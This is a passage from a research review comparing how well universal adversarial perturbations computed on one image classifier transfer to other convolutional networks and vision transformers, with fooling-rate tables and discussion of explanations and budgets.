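DM-UAP alters the network's weights and the images before each update, and is intended partly to improve transfer. The fullest test of its transfer is the comparison by Zhang and colleagues with AlexNet as the source. The table shows the average fooling rate on GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

| Method | 10,000 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 algorithm | 32.4% | 19.5% |
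| GAP | 41.6% | 38.4% |
| AT-UAP | 50.8% | 39.3% |
| SGA | 51.6% | 41.9% |
| SPGD | 52.8% | 42.4% |
| DM-UAP | 56.0% | 50.9% |

DM-UAP leads SPGD by 3 points with 10,000 images and by 8.5 with 500, though SPGD is slightly ahead on GoogLeNet with 10,000 images (54.2% against 54.0%).

AT-UAP alters only the images, so comparing it with DM-UAP is the closest test of the effect of altering the weights. On other networks, the gap between the two methods is 5 points with 10,000 images and 12 with 500, compared with 3 points when ResNet-152 is both source and target. This supports the idea that altering the weights helps mainly with other networks. However, the methods also differ in their losses, in how far they move the images and in the number of updates, which may explain part of the gap.

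AT-UAP also shows that a method can fit the source network better but transfer worse. With 500 images, it fools AlexNet, the source, on 94% of images, against 89% for SPGD, but does 3 points worse than SPGD on the other four networks.

### Transformers as sources and targets

Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on three vision transformers, ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT, and tested them on the five convolutional networks. Perturbations computed on ViT-B fooled the networks on an average of 40.5% of images with SPGD and 54.6% with DM-UAP. This 14-point gain is more than four times the gain when AlexNet was the source and 10,000 images were used. DM-UAP had the highest fooling rate on every convolutional network for all three transformers.

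Ye and colleagues tested both directions. They used three sizes of DeiT (tiny, small and base) along with their six convolutional networks, which gives four groups of source and target:

| Source | Target | Average fooling rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Other convolutional networks | 63% | 39% to 96% |
| Convolutional | DeiT | 20% | 13% to 32% |
| DeiT | Convolutional | 42% | 22% to 57% |
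| DeiT | Other sizes of DeiT | 29% | 20% to 37% |

Universal perturbations can fool DeiT despite the low rates. The ones Ye and colleagues computed directly on the three sizes of DeiT fooled the network on 93%, 83% and 86% of images. So the 31% that dense singular vectors reached on DeiT is due more to the weakness of that attack than to the strength of the network.

DeiT-base is the hardest target. Perturbations from the six convolutional networks changed 13% to 15% of its predicted labels, only slightly more than random noise does on a convolutional network. Ye and colleagues give no noise baseline for DeiT, so some of these rates may reflect no transfer.

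Attacks on single images show the same asymmetry between the two kinds of network. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, used a budget of 16 and counted every misclassified image as a success. Perturbations from ResNets succeeded on ViT 14% to 18% of the time, and those from ViT succeeded on ResNets 21% to 41%. Transfer between the two sizes of ViT was 85% to 91%, far above the 29% between sizes of DeiT. The larger budget and looser measure account for some of the gap. A perturbation made for one image may also exploit features that two transformers share on that image, whereas a universal one has to rely on features they share across all images.

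MLP-Mixer is a third kind of network, which mixes information between patches using fully connected layers. Benz and colleagues found that universal perturbations with a budget of 10 fooled the Mixer networks more than 95% of the time in all their tests, while ViT and the ResNets were more robust to perturbations computed on other networks. Mixer was usually more robust than the ResNets to single-image attacks, so a network's robustness to those attacks doesn't predict its robustness to universal perturbations computed on other networks.

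The newest classifiers in these comparisons date from 2022. The supplement to *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) tests the paper's method, PSP-UAP, on ConvNeXt-B, a modernized convolutional network, and on DeiT3. A perturbation computed on ConvNeXt-B fooled that network on 87% of images, the five older convolutional networks on 59% on average, and DeiT3 on 14%. The 2026 driving paper found no earlier work on universal attacks against the vision-language models that now steer experimental cars. It studies physical patches, which don't have to respect a pixel budget.

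### Do early layers transfer better?

Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that edge-like noise disrupts networks of all architectures because they learn to detect similar low-level patterns, such as edges. The same idea motivates *TRM-UAP* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a method that uses no real photographs and raises activations only in a network's earlier convolutional layers.

This attack transfers well for one that uses no photographs. Its average over five sources is 60%, between the averages for SPGD and SGA, even though its perturbations fool only 86% of images on their own networks. The paper's caption describes the rows of its matrix as targets, but PSP-UAP's supplement reprints the same rows as sources. The supplement's reading matches the other matrices, where AlexNet is a poor source and the VGG networks are easy targets. PSP-UAP, which also uses layer activations, averages 70%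 on the other networks, above every method in the tables of Liu and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues.

The evidence that early layers are the cause is weaker than these averages suggest. The TRM-UAP experiments that varied the number of layers measured fooling rates only on the source network, so they can't show which layers help transfer. PSP-UAP worked best with every convolutional layer on AlexNet and the two VGG networks, the first 65% on ResNet-152, 55% on GoogLeNet and 20% on Inception-v3. Leaving out late layers therefore seems to help only on the deeper networks. PSP-UAP also rotates, rescales and shuffles its inputs. According to its supplement, this improves transfer but sometimes slightly lowers the fooling rate on the source network.

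By contrast, Ye and colleagues' method attacks the last hidden layer, the one furthest from edge detection. Its average transfer rate on the five networks of the SGA matrix is 62.6%, about the same as SGA's. An attack can therefore transfer well without targeting early layers, although a perturbation that disrupts the last layer may do so by disturbing edge detection in earlier ones.

Dense singular vectors transfer less widely than they should if shared edge detectors explained transfer, since these vectors mostly come from early or middle layers. In the matrix of Kuvshinova and colleagues, which covers nine networks but no VGG, the average transfer rate is 22%. The vector from ResNet-101 fools 50% of images on ResNet-101 itself but an average of 18% on the other networks, and only 27% on ResNet-152. Two vectors from other networks reach 90% and 88% on Inception-V3, whose own vector fools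 only 28%. Cropping or padding the perturbations to fit a different input size may partly explain these two results. The higher transfer rates reported in 2017 are probably due in large part to the VGG networks, which are easy to fool.

### Sparse perturbations and weak sources

The sparse singular vectors, which change 5% of the pixels by up to the full brightness range, average 54% in transfer, compared with 22% for the dense ones. Kuvshinova and colleagues take this as evidence that the sparse attack is highly transferable. But the two budgets differ so much that the higher transfer could come from sparsity or from the size of the changes.

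In the matrix for sparse perturbations, the one from EfficientNet-B3 fools 15% of images on EfficientNet-B3 itself and 77% on ResNet-101. Perturbations from the eight other networks each fool at least 76% on ResNet-101 and at most 15% on EfficientNet-B3. The fooling rate depends almost entirely on the target network. ResNet-101 may simply fail on most images when 5% of their pixels are set to extreme values.

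The same thing happens within the ordinary budget. The perturbation that PSP-UAP computes on DeiT3 fools DeiT3 on 9.5% of images, about what noise achieves on convolutional networks, but it fools the five older convolutional networks on an average of 43%. TRM-UAP does slightly worse, with 7% on DeiT3 and 36% on the older networks. Neither method found a weakness in DeiT3 to transfer, yet both perturbations fooled the older networks three to four times as often as noise.

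This suggests that the older convolutional networks are sensitive to many regular patterns, whatever their source. Tsuzuku's finding that several networks are vulnerable to waves of particular frequencies is consistent with this. If so, random noise is too weak a baseline for transfer, because an attacker could get some of the 50% that separates networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet-152 with a fixed pattern of stripes or checks and no source network. Measuring the fooling rates of a few such patterns on the same networks, with a budget of 10, would take only forward passes.

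### Other explanations

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites studies that found similar perturbations across related architectures, and others that link transfer to model complexity and to how well perturbations align with the models' weight vectors. The VGG networks fit the first finding, as do ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. DeiT does not, because its perturbations fool convolutional networks more often than they fool other sizes of DeiT, even though all three sizes share one design.

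Benz and colleagues attribute some of the weakness of convolutional networks to shift-invariance, meaning that a filter responds to a feature wherever it appears. They trained three small networks to tell an image with a vertical stripe from one with a horizontal stripe. The perturbation for the convolutional network repeated stripes across the whole image, while the one for a fully connected network had a single stripe in the centre and the one for a transformer had square patches. The convolutional network also needed the smallest perturbation, with a 2-norm of 12.6, compared with 25.1 and 27.8 for the other two. A repeating pattern should work on any network that looks for the same feature everywhere, which would explain why perturbations transfer well between convolutional networks but poorly from them to transformers. However, Benz and colleagues call the link vague, and their experiment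 used only two images.

Their second explanation is that convolutional networks rely more on fine detail (high frequencies) and ViT more on coarse structure (low frequencies), so a fine-grained pattern from a ResNet would have little effect on a transformer. That matches the 20% figure for transfer from convolutional networks to DeiT. Neither explanation accounts for the low transfer between sizes of DeiT.

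Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a geometric explanation, in which decision boundaries near different images face in related directions. They measured this within CaffeNet. Transfer would also require the boundaries of two networks to face in related directions, which they did not measure. Computing DeepFool vectors for the same images on both networks and comparing the subspaces they span would test this directly and show whether the overlap explains the transfer figures of 93% between VGG-16 and VGG-19 and 49% between VGG-16 and ResNet-152.

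### The budget and the defences of the target

The budget affects transfer more than most changes of method do. With ResNet-50 as the source, PSP-UAP fooled 45% of images on average over DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v3 and Inception-v3 at a budget of 8, 60% at 10 and 85% at 16. On ResNet-50, the rates were 66%, 78% and 95%. Raising the budget from 10 to 16 narrowed the gap between source and target from 18 points to 10. Single-image attacks are often tested at 16, so their transfer rates are not comparable with the universal results at 10.

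Real systems also process images before classifying them. JPEG compression lowered the average transfer rate of PSP-UAP's ResNet-152 perturbation from 78% to 65%. The same perturbation had a fooling rate of 20% on an Inception-v3 and 13% on an Inception-ResNet-v2, both trained to resist adversarial examples.
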